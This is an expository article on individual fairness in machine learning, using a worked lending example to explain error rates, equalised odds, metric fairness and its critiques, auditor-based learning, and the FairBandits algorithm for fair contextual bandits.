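# Individual fairness as equal error rates for every single person, and what it assumes about the true labels

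## Error rates, true labels and what a rate means for one person

Individual fairness is a family of requirements for automated decisions about people, such as who gets a loan, a job interview or release on bail. Most fairness rules in machine learning compare groups, such as men and women, but individual fairness rules protect each person separately. In 2012, Cynthia Dwork and colleagues proposed the best-known rule, which requires similar treatment for similar people. In 2016, Matthew Joseph and colleagues proposed a rule against favouring a less qualified person over a more qualified one. Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2018), in *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering*, interpreted the 2016 rule as requiring equal error rates across people, with each person as a group of one. Whether a decision maker can meet that requirement in a useful way depends on what it may assume about the correct answers,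 called true labels.

### A lender and eight applicants

Suppose a lender has eight applicants, four from north of a river and four from south of it. The lender knows two *features* of each applicant, or facts it can use in its decision: a credit score out of 100 and the percentage of income that already goes on debts. Each applicant with features x also has a *true label* y(x), which is 1 if the applicant would repay and 0 if not.

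| Applicant | Side of river | Credit score | Debt (% of income) | True label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | north | 90 | 20 | 1 |
| Ben | north | 50 | 10 | 1 |
| Carla | north | 70 | 50 | 0 |
| Dev | north | 30 | 30 | 0 |
| Eva | south | 80 | 20 | 1 |
| Farid | south | 60 | 10 | 1 |
| Gita | south | 75 | 45 | 0 |
| Hugo | south | 25 | 20 | 0 |

The lender cannot see the last column when it decides. It learns a person's label only by lending to them and waiting, so it never learns the labels of the people it turns away. The column is there because nobody can count errors without it. Morgenstern and Roth (2021), in *Fairness in Prediction and Allocation*, make a related simplification in their definitions by treating the labels in the data as the true ones, although they warn that real records often hold a stand-in, such as an arrest in place of a crime.

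A *classifier* is a rule that turns features into a decision, here 1 for a loan and 0 for a refusal. Suppose the lender accepts everyone with a score of 65 or more. This classifier is *deterministic*, because the same features always lead to the same decision. The lender accepts Ana, Carla, Eva and Gita. Carla and Gita will not repay, so they are *false positives*. Ben and Farid would have repaid but are refused, so they are *false negatives*.

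The *false positive rate* is the share the classifier accepts among people whose true label is negative, and the *false negative rate* is the share it refuses among people whose true label is positive. If four applicants would not repay and the lender accepts two of them, its false positive rate is 2/4, or 0.5. If four others would repay and it refuses two of them, its false negative rate is also 0.5, meaning that half of the good borrowers go without a loan. The share of refusals that are mistakes is a different quantity, because its denominator is everyone the lender refuses, though here it is also 0.5.

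The two errors hurt different people. When the lender accepts Carla, the lender loses money. When it refuses Ben, he loses a loan that he would have paid back, so a borrower worried about unfair treatment will look at the false negative rate. A defendant facing detention will look at the false positive rate instead. If label 1 means that a defendant would commit another crime, and the court detains those whom the classifier marks 1, then a false positive is a person whom the court locks up even though they would not have committed another crime. Morgenstern and Roth likewise say that false negatives do the most harm when the decision gives people something good, and false positives when it imposes something bad.

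The best-known figures on detention concern COMPAS, software that US courts use to predict reoffending. The news organisation ProPublica found that COMPAS had labelled as higher risk 44.9% of the African American defendants who did not reoffend, compared with 23.5% of the white defendants who did not. *Fairness in Machine Learning* (de Raaij, 2026) reproduces these false positive rates for a Harvard course.

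The names "false positive" and "false negative" are a poor guide to the harm each error does, because they depend on which outcome someone chose to call positive. The textbook chapter *Classification* points out that people who predict loan default commonly make default the positive class, which swaps false positives and false negatives. In *Fairness Theatre* (2026), a study of systems that flag students at risk of failing, the positive class is "predicted successful", so a false positive is a struggling student whom the system fails to flag and who gets no help. In the lender example, 1 always means "would repay".

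### Equal rates across groups

Fairness enters when someone compares the rates between groups. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, gave the two standard definitions. *Equalised odds* requires that, among people with the same true label, the chance of acceptance be the same in every group:

Pr[accept | y = 1, north] = Pr[accept | y = 1, south]

Pr[accept | y = 0, north] = Pr[accept | y = 0, south]

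The first line equalises false negative rates, since a false negative is a good borrower whom the lender rejects. The second equalises false positive rates. *Equal opportunity* requires only the first line, so people who would repay should have the same chance of a loan whichever group they belong to. (Kearns and colleagues instead use "equal opportunity" for equal false positive rates.) One attraction of both conditions is that a perfect classifier always satisfies them. If the groups repay at different rates, a perfect classifier would break a rule that demands equal acceptance rates.

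The lender's cut-off satisfies equalised odds because, on each side of the river, it refuses one of two good borrowers and accepts one of two bad ones.

A single cut-off can give two groups equal error rates by coincidence, but it usually won't. De Raaij works through a case in which the lender knows each person's exact probability of repaying and lends to anyone at 75% or above. The probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 1 in one group and from one half to 1 in the other. The false negative rate, which is the share of future repayers who are refused a loan, is about 0.56 in the first group and 0.41 in the second, even though the lender has perfect information and holds everyone to the same standard.

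Hardt and colleagues measured how much profit a lender loses by repairing such gaps. They took 301,536 American credit scores from 2003, grouped by race, and imagined a lender that profits only when at least 82% of borrowers at a given score stay out of default. Accepting a defaulter costs that lender about four and a half times as much as refusing a good borrower. One cut-off for all races earned 99.3% of the maximum profit, but it left black non-defaulters much less likely to qualify than white or Asian ones. Equal opportunity earned 92.8% and equalised odds 80.2%. Equalised odds earned less because the lender had to classify every group as inaccurately as the one it predicts worst, even when it had better information about the others.

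Hardt and colleagues had to let the classifier make some decisions at random to reach equalised odds. Each cut-off gives a group one pair of error rates, and two groups may have no useful pair in common. Choosing at random between two cut-offs produces pairs in between. If one cut-off has a false positive rate of 0.2 and a false negative rate of 0.4, and another has 0.4 and 0.2, then tossing a fair coin to pick between them gives 0.3 for both rates. In practice, the lender sets two cut-offs for a group, approves applicants above the upper one, rejects those below the lower one, and decides at random for those in between.

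### A rate for one person

A rule of this kind is a *randomised classifier*. It assigns each person a probability of acceptance p(x), then decides at random using that probability. A deterministic classifier is the special case in which p(x) is always 0 or 1.

Randomness changes what the word "rate" can mean. An error rate is usually an average over people, so a false negative rate of 0.5 means that the lender refuses two of the four good borrowers. Under the cut-off, a single good borrower's false negative rate can only be 0 or 1. The cut-off refuses Ben every time, so his rate is 1, and it never refuses Ana, so hers is 0.

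Suppose the lender replaces the cut-off with a lottery in which an applicant's percentage chance of a loan equals their credit score. Ben gets a loan with probability 0.5. If he applied repeatedly, with a new draw each time and nothing else about him changed, the lender would wrongly refuse him in half of the draws. That frequency is his *individual error rate*. It is still an average, but over the classifier's random draws for one person. The individual error rate is 1 − p(x) for someone who would repay and p(x) for someone who would not.

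| Applicant | True label | Chance of a loan in the lottery | Type of error possible | Individual error rate, cut-off | Individual error rate, lottery |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 1 | 0.90 | false negative | 0 | 0.10 |
| Ben | 1 | 0.50 | false negative | 1 | 0.50 |
| Carla | 0 | 0.70 | false positive | 1 | 0.70 |
| Dev | 0 | 0.30 | false positive | 0 | 0.30 |
| Eva | 1 | 0.80 | false negative | 0 | 0.20 |
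| Farid | 1 | 0.60 | false negative | 1 | 0.40 |
| Gita | 0 | 0.75 | false positive | 1 | 0.75 |
| Hugo | 0 | 0.25 | false positive | 0 | 0.25 |

Each person has only one kind of error rate. Ana would repay, so the lender can wrongly refuse her but cannot wrongly accept her, and she has no false positive rate. "The same false positive and false negative rate for everyone" can therefore only mean that all good borrowers share one false negative rate and all bad borrowers share one false positive rate. The lottery fails this condition because Ben's risk of a wrongful refusal is five times Ana's.

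The usual group rate is the mean of these individual rates. North of the river, the lottery's false negative rate is the average of Ana's 0.10 and Ben's 0.50, which is 0.30. South of the river, Eva's 0.20 and Farid's 0.40 also average 0.30. The false positive rates are (0.70 + 0.30)/2 in the north and (0.75 + 0.25)/2 in the south, both 0.50. The lottery therefore satisfies equalised odds, although individual false negative rates range from 0.10 to 0.50.

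Kearns and colleagues define a group's false positive rate as a probability over both the random draw of a person from the population and the classifier's own randomness. The draw drops out only in their remark about groups of one, where they specify that the randomness in the rates comes entirely from the classifier.

Chance could also enter in a third place, the *outcome* itself. In de Raaij's example, an applicant with a 60% probability of repaying has no settled label on the day of the decision. Ben's label, by contrast, is fixed at 1, and the 0.5 describes what the lender does. An individual error rate in this sense assumes that there is a fact about whether Ben would repay. It also describes a procedure that Ben goes through only once, in which he gets a single yes or no.

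### What each kind of definition promises

Equalised odds and equal opportunity are *statistical* definitions of fairness. They require some average to match across a few groups fixed in advance. An *individual* definition constrains how particular people are treated, often by comparing them in pairs.

A statistical definition can guarantee little to a given applicant, as the lender example shows. If the lender swapped Ana's and Ben's chances in the lottery, Ana, with a score of 90, would get a loan half the time, and Ben, with a score of 50, would get one nine times in ten. Ana would be five times as likely to be wrongly refused as before. But the northern false negative rate would stay at 0.30 and equalised odds would still hold, so she would have no grounds for complaint under that definition.

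Chouldechova and Roth (2018), in their workshop report *The Frontiers of Fairness in Machine Learning*, describe a trade-off between statistical and individual definitions of fairness. Statistical definitions, they write, need no assumptions about the data and are easy to verify, but their guarantees apply to "average" members of the protected groups. Individual definitions mean more to each person but seem to require much stronger assumptions. The similarity rule of 2012 requires an agreed measure of how alike two people are, and the 2016 rule requires knowing roughly what form the relationship between features and labels takes. Because of these obstacles, Chouldechova and Roth thought it unclear whether anyone could make individual fairness practical.

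This is a judgement about the methods known in 2018, not a theorem. But Benítez-Peña, Kolic and colleagues (2026), in *Trade-offs Between Individual and Group Fairness in Machine Learning*, still find individual fairness less common than group fairness in real deployments. They attribute its historical rarity in applied work to the difficulty of specifying similarity.

The lender would find the statistical kind easier because it can estimate the false negative rate north of the river from a decent sample of northern applicants whose outcomes it knows. Working out Ben's rate requires his own label, but the lender has only two numbers about him, so it needs some way to connect those numbers to the label.

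The assumption that does this most directly is *realizability*. *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise* (Diochnos, 2026) sets out its standard form, which is that some rule in the class the learner searches gives every person's true label. The assumption fails if the lender searches only cut-offs on the credit score, since Carla at 70 and Gita at 75 would default while Ben at 50 and Farid at 60 would repay. It holds if the lender also considers cut-offs on score minus debt, since everyone above 35 on that measure would repay and everyone below would default.

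## Treating similar people similarly (2011–2012)

Realizability ties Ben's two numbers to his label. The similarity rule of 2012 doesn't need this tie, because it ignores labels and depends only on how alike two applicants are. *Fairness Through Awareness* (Dwork, Hardt and colleagues, 2011) uses the example of a newspaper report on an advertising network that sorted website visitors into 66 market segments. The bank Capital One used these segments to choose which credit card to show each visitor. Such a system could steer members of a minority towards worse offers.

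One safeguard is *statistical parity*, which requires every group to receive each outcome at the same rate. Dwork and colleagues thought it too weak. An employer who wants to keep a minority out could interview the right number of its members but pick the least qualified, then cite their poor results as a reason to stop interviewing the minority. The interviews would satisfy parity, so the stronger candidates whom the employer passed over would have no grounds for complaint under it.

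### The Lipschitz condition

Write M(x) for the probabilities with which a classifier gives person x each possible outcome. Write d(x, x') for a number from 0 to 1 that states how different two people are for the task at hand. The rule is that, for every pair of people,

D(M(x), M(x')) ≤ d(x, x')

where D measures the difference between two sets of probabilities. Mathematicians call a bound of this form a *Lipschitz condition*. Most authors call the rule itself "individual fairness", but that name also covers its rivals, so *metric fairness* is clearer.

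The simplest choice for D is the statistical distance: add up the differences in probability over all outcomes, ignoring signs, and halve the total. A loan decision has two outcomes, with probabilities p(x) and 1 − p(x), so

D = ½ ( |p(x) − p(x')| + |(1 − p(x)) − (1 − p(x'))| ) = |p(x) − p(x')|

because the two terms are equal. For yes-or-no decisions the condition is therefore

|p(x) − p(x')| ≤ d(x, x')

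and two people's chances may differ by no more than the distance between them. (Dwork and colleagues also offer a stricter version that bounds the ratio of the chances, so that a 2% chance counts as far from a 1% chance.)

Suppose someone defines the distance between two of the lender's applicants as the difference between their credit scores, divided by 100. Ana scores 90, Carla 70 and Ben 50. The table compares the distances between them with the differences in their chances of acceptance under the cut-off at 65, the credit-score lottery, and a perfect classifier that accepts Ana and Ben and refuses Carla.

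| Pair | Distance | Gap, cut-off | Gap, lottery | Gap, perfect classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana and Carla | 0.2 | 0 | 0.2 | 1 |
| Carla and Ben | 0.2 | 1 | 0.2 | 1 |
| Ana and Ben | 0.4 | 1 | 0.4 | 0 |

The cut-off fails because it accepts Carla and refuses Ben, who are only 0.2 apart. The lottery only just meets the condition. The perfect classifier also fails, although it always satisfies equalised odds. Even a lender that knew all three labels could therefore not act on them fully. If it accepted Ana and Ben with certainty, it would have to accept Carla with a probability of at least 0.8. Any classifier that meets the condition makes an expected total of at least 0.8 errors across these three people.

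This happens because the condition doesn't involve true labels or errors. A lender that refuses everyone satisfies it, since all the gaps are zero. The lottery also satisfies it, even though its error rates differ from person to person. Accuracy is handled separately by a *loss function*, which measures how bad each outcome for each person would be for the decision maker. Dwork and colleagues look for the classifier with the lowest expected loss among those that meet the condition. This is a linear program, a kind of problem that computers solve efficiently.

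### Why the decisions have to be random

Under a deterministic classifier, the gap between two people's chances is either 0 or 1, so two people whose distance is below 1 must get the same decision. Ana is 0.2 from Carla and Carla is 0.2 from Ben, so a deterministic lender would have to accept all three or refuse all three. In a large population, short steps like these link almost everyone to almost everyone else, so the lender would have to give almost everyone the same decision.

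Zuo and Khalili (2026), in *Individual Fairness In Strategic Classification*, proved a version of this for applicants who respond to the rule by making an effort to improve their features. Suppose the cut-off is 65 and a loan is worth the effort of gaining up to ten points. Everyone who starts at 55 or above will get the loan, while someone at 54.9 will not try. The chance of a loan therefore jumps from 0 to 1 between two almost identical people. Zuo and Khalili allow the gap in chances to be any fixed multiple of the distance between two people's features, but no multiple is large enough, because the two people can be as close together as one likes. Effort also jumps at 55, from none to the amount needed to gain ten points, so the condition fails for effort too. The proof assumes that differences in features always show up in the score, and that the cut-off is too high for some people to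 reach.

Their remedy is to draw the cut-off at random. Two people then get different decisions only if the cut-off falls between their scores, which is unlikely when the scores are close. Let M be the permitted multiple and C the fastest rate at which the score changes with the features. If the probability density of the cut-off never exceeds M/C, the chance of separating two people is at most M/C times the difference in their scores. That difference is at most C times their distance, so the chance is at most M times their distance, as the condition requires. The lender's lottery works the same way, as a cut-off drawn evenly from 0 to 100 accepts Ben half the time.

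Fleisher (2021), in *What's Fair about Individual Fairness?*, cites an analysis by Johnson and Jordan of the legal maxim that like cases be treated alike. When stated in terms of distances, the maxim rules out sharp cutoffs such as a minimum driving age, which few people consider unjust or would want to replace with a lottery.

### Where the distance comes from

Metric fairness assumes that someone can supply the distance d. Dwork and colleagues write that d should ideally express "ground truth", meaning how similar two people really are for the task, not their true labels. Failing that, it should be the best approximation that society can agree on. They wanted d to be public and open to revision, and imagined that a regulator would impose it or a civil rights organisation would propose it. They admitted that justifying the availability of such a distance was one of the most challenging parts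 of their framework.

Dwork and colleagues pointed out that institutions already use rough measures of this kind, such as credit scores for loans and combinations of grades and test scores for college places. To build better ones, they suggested that machine learning might supply distances between members of the same group, while comparisons across groups would need human judgement. One could build a measure for the majority first, then use that judgement to match each minority member to a comparable member of the majority. Or one could ask a panel of experts for the distance between selected pairs and work out the rest, though they left open how many questions this would take. The number of pairs grows quickly, from 28 for the lender's eight applicants to about 500 billion for a million applicants.

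The choice of distance greatly affects how differently the lender may treat two people. If the lender measured distance by score minus debt, Ana would be at 70, Ben at 40 and Carla at 20. Ana and Carla would then be 0.5 apart instead of 0.2, and the lender could favour Ana much more. A distance computed from the true labels would change the rule even more, and the equal-error reading of 2017 relies on such a distance.

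### What the condition lets through

Fleisher gives two cases in which similar people get similar treatment but the result is plainly unfair. In one, a college rejects every applicant. In the other, the makers of a tool that predicts reoffending raise every defendant's risk score by the same large amount for no reason. Fleisher knows of no reply that would show that similar treatment is enough for fairness. The loss function gives some protection in the first case, because a college that rejects everyone has no students. It helps less in the second, because an authority that worries more about missing reoffenders than about wrongly detaining people may accept inflated scores.

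These cases harm everyone. Räz (2023) proved in *Gerrymandering Individual Fairness* that a decision maker can also harm one group more than another without breaking the condition. *Gerrymandering* here means altering a classifier so that one fairness measure still holds while another gets worse. Räz starts from scores that satisfy the condition and changes them without moving any two further apart, so the new scores also satisfy it.

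One such change gives every score in a range the same value. In the lender's lottery, the average chance of a loan is 0.60 both north and south of the river. Suppose the lender sets every chance between 0.50 and 0.60 to 0.50 and lowers every chance above 0.60 by 0.10. Farid's chance drops to 0.50, while Ben's doesn't change. The average falls to 0.55 in the north and 0.525 in the south, and the false negative rate rises from 0.30 in both places to 0.35 in the north and 0.40 in the south. Räz's general result is that if one group is more concentrated in the range, and equal shares of both groups lie above it, then setting every score in the range to its lowest value reduces that group's average score by at least as much as the other group's.

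A second change, which Räz calls folding, reverses the order of people within a range. If Ana, Carla and Ben are the only applicants, the lender can swap Ana's 0.90 with Ben's 0.50, and every gap in the table stays the same. The same swap satisfied equalised odds, but it would fail here if Eva also applied. She is 0.1 from Ana, and her chance of 0.80 would be 0.30 above Ana's. To favour low scores and still treat similar people similarly, the lender would have to reverse the order of Ana's neighbours too.

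The best reply is a theorem in the original paper that limits how much such tricks can harm a group. The smallest total distance comes from pairing Ana with Eva (0.10), Carla with Gita (0.05), Ben with Farid (0.10) and Dev with Hugo (0.05). The chances of two paired applicants can differ by at most the distance between them, so the average chances of northern and southern applicants can differ by at most the average distance, which is 0.075. This average is the *Earthmover distance* between the groups. Dwork and colleagues proved that it is the largest gap the condition permits, provided that d obeys the usual laws of distance and never exceeds 1. The squeeze opened a gap of 0.025, which is within this limit.

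That protection is weaker for groups with very different scores, which are the ones people tend to worry about. Räz also accepts that the attack works only if the groups have different distributions of scores, and that it hurts members of other groups in the same range. A separate check on the order of scores would reveal folding but not squeezing, which can happen innocently when someone sorts scores into risk bands. Räz therefore recommends combining individual rules with group rules, as does Fleisher.

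### The judgements inside the distance

Fleisher's deeper objection is that metric fairness cannot define fairness, because you have to know what is fair before you can write down the distance. Fleisher compares two universities. The first trains a system on its past admissions, and the system learns to favour white applicants. Its predictions of student success are accurate, because racism on campus does hold black students back. The second adds points to black applicants' test scores because, among other reasons, they have had less access to test preparation. For each university, someone could write a distance that treats race as relevant and makes its system satisfy metric fairness. Only a moral judgement about when race may count can distinguish the two cases, and metric fairness does not help in making that judgement.

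Räz shows that the rule means little if nobody restricts the distance. For example, the features might include something unique to each person, such as a fingerprint, and the distance between any two different people might be 1. Every classifier then passes, because chances never differ by more than 1. If the distance between all people is instead 0, everyone must have the same chance.

A defender can accept all this and still find the rule useful. People can make their moral judgements once, record them in the distance, and then use the rule to check many decisions. Fleisher calls this reply promising, though it gives up the claim that the rule defines fairness. It also fits the aim of Dwork and colleagues, who wanted to make these judgements public. Räz agrees that making them explicit has merit but questions why they should be expressed as distances.

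Fleisher doubts that a distance can always represent judgments of similarity. In one example, an admissions committee cannot decide between Bridget, who volunteers for charity, and Claire, who wins science competitions. Both have the same grades and a score of 1300 on the SAT, the American college admissions test. Claire retakes the test and gets 1320. The committee still cannot decide between her and Bridget, although it would prefer the new Claire to the old one. Fleisher infers that the distance from Bridget to each version of Claire is about zero, while the distance between the two versions is clearly larger. This breaks the *triangle inequality*, the rule that the distance between two points is never greater than the total distance when going through a third.

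This inference is open to challenge, because being unable to rank two people is different from finding them similar. A volunteer and a science prizewinner could be far apart on a reasonable measure even if neither is better, and the triangle inequality would then hold. Whoever had to choose the distance between Bridget and Claire would still face Fleisher's more general point that some values are hard to add up into one number.

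### Whether the rule is really about individuals

*On the Apparent Conflict Between Individual and Group Fairness* (Binns, 2020) argues that the disagreement is about why groups differ, not about individual and group fairness themselves, which many researchers treat as rival principles. Suppose a college believes that adversity lowers the SAT scores of group A by 100 points. It can adjust the distance so that a 1500 from group A counts as similar to a 1600 from group B, or it can require statistical parity. If it instead believes that the difference reflects free choices, it can leave the distance unadjusted, or use a group rule called *equal calibration*, under which a given score implies the same probability of success in every group. Individual and group fairness conflict when someone combines the unadjusted distance with statistical parity, because the two rest on opposite beliefs about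 why the scores differ.

This removes the conflict only for someone who has decided what the causes are, and Binns concedes that agreement on them is hard to reach, both empirically and politically. Once the distance is fixed, the mathematical conflict remains. Dwork and colleagues describe a small group whose members nearly all have low credit scores, far from most of the population. A lender that must satisfy both the condition and parity has to treat practically everyone alike. For such cases, they suggested keeping the condition within each group, imposing parity between the groups, and relaxing the condition for pairs with one person from each group. They also considered adjusting the distance itself, an approach Binns develops.

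Binns adds that metric fairness does not treat people as individuals. Everyone with the same features gets the same chance, so the rule generalises about small groups. Räz answers that if the features are rich enough, no two people share all of them, and the rule can distinguish between any two people. But with features that rich, a careless choice of distance lets every classifier pass. Eva (2024), in *Individual Fairness, Base Rate Tracking and the Lipschitz Condition*, goes further than Binns and argues that group criteria are at least as powerful as individual ones for diagnosing bias.

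One practical difference remains despite these arguments. In *What's Individual About Individual Fairness?*, Ben-David, Gourdeau and colleagues (2025) propose that individual notions are distinctive because any failure to satisfy them should produce finite evidence. Metric fairness fits this well. Given the distance and the classifier's probabilities, comparing Carla and Ben is enough to prove that the cut-off breaks the rule, whereas estimating an error rate for a whole population requires a sample.

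### Auditors in place of a stated distance

If one pair is enough to prove unfairness, perhaps people can point to unfair pairs without stating a distance. *Metric-Free Individual Fairness in Online Learning* (Bechavod, Jung and Wu, 2020) built on earlier work by Gillen and colleagues to turn this idea into a learning method. In each round, a small batch of people arrives and the learner gives each of them a chance of acceptance. An auditor reviews these chances and, if any pair's chances differ by more than their distance plus a tolerance α, names one such pair without giving a number. The learner also sees the true labels, then updates its classifier using a loss that combines its errors with a penalty for the gap in the flagged pair.

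Bechavod and colleagues proved that the number of rounds with a violation grows more slowly than the number of rounds, so violations become rare. The learner's *regret*, meaning the errors it makes beyond those of the best classifier that would have been fair in every round, also grows more slowly than the number of rounds. The 2020 method does not require the distance to follow a particular formula or the auditor to report every violation, as the method of Gillen and colleagues did. The distance does not have to obey the triangle inequality either, so Bridget and Claire would not be a problem in that respect.

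A lender does not learn the labels of people it refuses, and a single auditor may have unusual views. *Monotone Individual Fairness* (Bechavod, 2024) addresses both problems. Its method takes reports from a panel of auditors and combines them by any rule under which an extra objection can never cancel a complaint. For any given pair of people, the panel is equivalent to one of its members. Suppose three auditors would put Ana and Ben at distances of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4. With a tolerance of zero, a majority objects exactly when the gap between Ana's and Ben's chances exceeds 0.2, so the middle auditor decides. Over T rounds, the bound on violations grows in proportion to T^(3/4) if the learner sees every label, and T^(5/6) if it sees only the labels of people it accepts. Over a million rounds, ignoring constant factors, these bounds are about 32,000 and 100,000 violations.

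These methods still assume that each auditor has a distance in mind and notices when the learner violates it by more than the tolerance. The guarantee also covers only fairness as the auditors judge it. Fleisher objects that people's biases are often systematic, so pooling many opinions removes random error but not shared prejudice. If all three auditors think Ana and Ben are less alike than they really are, so does the middle one, and the learner will treat Ben worse than it should without drawing a complaint.

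## Never favouring the less qualified while learning who is qualified (2016)

A lender that doubts its auditors could instead compare applicants by how likely they are to repay. *Fairness in Learning* (Joseph, Kearns and colleagues, 2016) defines a person's *quality* as the reward the decision maker expects from choosing them, given their features. If a repaid loan counts as 1 and a default as 0, quality is the probability of repayment. The paper's rule forbids the lender to favour an applicant over someone of equal or higher quality. Nobody has to supply a distance, but the lender doesn't know anyone's quality at first and can only find out by lending. The rule must still hold from the first loan.

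### One loan and k applicants

Their model is a *contextual bandit*, named after the slot machine, or one-armed bandit. A gambler facing a row of slot machines learns how well each one pays only by playing it. "Contextual" means that the gambler sees some information about each machine before choosing.

In the lending version, applicants come from k populations, such as ethnic groups. In each round, one applicant from each population arrives, and the lender sees the features of all k. It lends to exactly one of them and later learns whether that person repays, but not whether the others would have.

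An applicant from population j with features x has quality f_j(x). Each population has its own function, so the same feature, such as a test score, can indicate different quality in different populations. The lender doesn't know the functions but knows a class that contains them, such as all linear functions of the features. This is the realizability assumption again, applied to probabilities of repayment instead of labels.

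*Regret* is the total quality the lender loses by not knowing the functions. If the best applicant in a round has a quality of 0.9 and the lender picks one with 0.7, its regret grows by 0.2. If the lender learns well, its average regret per round shrinks towards zero.

### The definition

Let p_j be the lender's chance of choosing population j's applicant in a given round, after everything it has seen so far. The lender's method is *δ-fair* if, with probability at least 1 − δ, the following holds in every round and for every pair of populations i and j:

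p_i > p_j only if f_i(x_i) > f_j(x_j)

The method must meet this standard no matter who applies or which functions in the class are the true ones. The δ allows for bad luck, such as a run of defaults among good borrowers that misleads the lender. With δ = 0.05, there is at least a 95% chance that every round is fair.

Two applicants of equal quality must have equal chances, because neither may be favoured over the other. The lender does not have to favour the better of two unequal applicants, so a lottery that gives each of the k applicants a chance of 1/k is always fair. A population that is less creditworthy on average may receive fewer loans, but on any day when its applicant is at least as good as another population's, the lender cannot favour the other applicant.

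Liu, Radanovic and colleagues (2017), in *Calibrated Fairness in Bandits*, criticise the rule for allowing a random choice even when one population is much better. They also object that a population with a tiny advantage in average quality may get every loan. In their example, one option always pays 1, while another pays 2 with probability 0.4 and otherwise nothing. The averages are 1 and 0.8, so the 2016 rule lets the decision maker choose the first every time, although the second would have paid more in 40% of rounds. Liu and colleagues would choose each option as often as it turns out best, here 60% and 40% of the time. They accept that the objection about tiny advantages disappears if the features remove all uncertainty about a person's quality, because the lender then judges the person rather than the population's average.

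### Why a harmless-looking rule slows learning

A lender that knew the functions would lend to the best applicant in each round and break ties at random, which already satisfies the rule. Joseph and colleagues found that the rule restricts the lender only while it is still learning. Metric fairness, by contrast, can stop even a fully informed lender from acting on what it knows, as it did with Ana, Ben and Carla.

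Bandit algorithms usually keep a *confidence interval* for each option, a range that very probably contains its true quality. A standard method, UCB ("upper confidence bound"), picks the option whose interval reaches highest. Suppose the lender has lent often to one population and puts its quality between 0.75 and 0.85. It has barely tried a second population, whose interval runs from 0.20 to 0.90, so UCB picks the second. This helps the lender learn, because it either discovers an excellent population or collects evidence that lowers the upper bound. But if the second applicant's quality is actually 0.30, the lender has turned away a far better applicant to gain information. Sticking with the familiar population would also be unfair if the second applicant's quality were 0.88. While the two intervals overlap, the lender can be sure of not favouring the less qualified applicant only by giving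 both an equal chance.

In a sequel, *Fair Algorithms for Infinite and Contextual Bandits*, Joseph, Kearns and colleagues (2016) drop the populations and compare any two individuals. They point out that although unfair rounds become rarer as UCB learns, the total number of people mistreated can still be large. They also saw no clear way to permit a small fraction of unfair rounds without permitting discrimination against an equally small population.

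### FairBandits, step by step

Joseph and colleagues first solved the case without features, in which everyone from the same population has the same quality. It would suit a loan officer who has sorted applicants into k classes and cannot tell the members of a class apart. Their algorithm, FairBandits, starts with every population active and gives each an interval from 0 to 1. It then repeats four steps:

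1. Find the active population whose interval has the highest upper end.
2. Call two populations *linked* if their intervals overlap, and *chained* if a series of links connects them. Keep the active populations that are chained to the one from step 1, and drop the rest for good.
3. Pick one of the remaining populations at random, with equal chances, and lend to its applicant.
4. Use the outcome to update that population's average and interval.

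Suppose the lender has five populations and has reached the intervals below.

| Applicant | Interval for quality | Linked to | Chance under UCB | Chance under FairBandits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 to 0.30 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.25 to 0.40 | 1 and 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.35 to 0.50 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.70 to 0.80 | 5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 5 | 0.78 to 0.90 | 4 | 1 | 0.5 |

Applicant 5's interval has the highest upper end. Applicant 4 is linked to applicant 5 because both could have a quality between 0.78 and 0.80. Nobody else is linked to them, since applicant 3's interval stops at 0.50 and applicant 4's starts at 0.70. FairBandits therefore chooses between applicants 4 and 5 with equal probability and drops the other three populations. UCB would give applicant 5 the loan for certain, which would be unfair if applicant 4's quality were 0.80 and applicant 5's were 0.79.

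Applicants 1 and 3 are not linked, because their intervals don't overlap, so the lender can be confident that applicant 3 is better. They are still chained, because applicant 2's interval overlaps both of theirs.

Chaining matters most when the chain includes the top applicant. Suppose applicant 3's interval ran from 0.35 to 0.72 and overlapped applicant 4's. All five applicants would then form one chain, and each would get the loan with probability 0.2. Applicant 1, whose quality is at most 0.30, would have the same chance as applicant 5, whose quality is at least 0.78. The lender has no safe alternative to this seemingly absurd result. Applicants 5 and 4 might be equally good, so they need equal chances. The same is true of 4 and 3, 3 and 2, and 2 and 1, so all five chances must be equal.

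If every true quality lay at the middle of its interval, choosing at random from the long chain of all five applicants would give an average quality of 0.53, against 0.84 for the best applicant, so the lender would lose 0.31 per round. With the original intervals, the lender would choose at random between applicants 4 and 5 and lose only 0.045 per round. But each loan brings more data, so the intervals narrow and long chains break up. Lecture notes for the University of Pennsylvania's *Fairness in ML* illustrate this with a similar row of loan applicants.

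The width of the intervals determines how long this takes. After n loans to a population, its interval in round t extends on either side of the observed repayment rate by

√( ln(π²t² / 3δ) / 2n )

where π is the usual 3.14. With δ = 0.05 and t = 1,000, the interval extends 0.21 each way after 200 loans and 0.11 after 800. Halving the width takes about four times as many loans.

With this formula, the chance that any interval misses the true quality in round t is at most 6δ/(π²t²). Because 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … equals π²/6, the chance that any interval ever misses is at most δ. If none misses, every population that FairBandits drops is worse than every population it keeps, and it chooses among those it keeps with equal probability, so FairBandits is δ-fair.

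### The cost of fairness with k populations

The regret of FairBandits follows from the length of the chains. If all k populations are still active after t rounds, each has received about t/k loans, so its interval has a width of order √(k/t). A chain can run through k such intervals, which means that the worst active population may be k√(k/t) below the best. Adding this up over T rounds gives a total regret of order

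√(k³T)

up to a logarithmic factor. Joseph and colleagues prove this bound for δ below 1/√T.

A lender can lose at most 1 per round, so the bound on average regret, √(k³/T), is useful only when it is below 1. That takes more than k³ rounds, while UCB needs only on the order of k. Ignoring constants and logarithms, a lender with 10 populations needs about 1,000 rounds instead of 10, and one with 100 populations needs a million instead of 100.

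Joseph and colleagues prove that a cleverer algorithm could not avoid this. For some sets of populations, every δ-fair method loses a constant amount per round for at least on the order of k³ ln(1/δ) rounds. In their proof, population i has a quality of either 1/3 + i/(3k) or 1/3 + (i+1)/(3k), with equal probability. With ten populations, the first has quality 11/30 or 12/30, the second 12/30 or 13/30, and so on up to the tenth, which has 20/30 or 21/30. Any two neighbouring populations have a one in four chance of being equal in quality.

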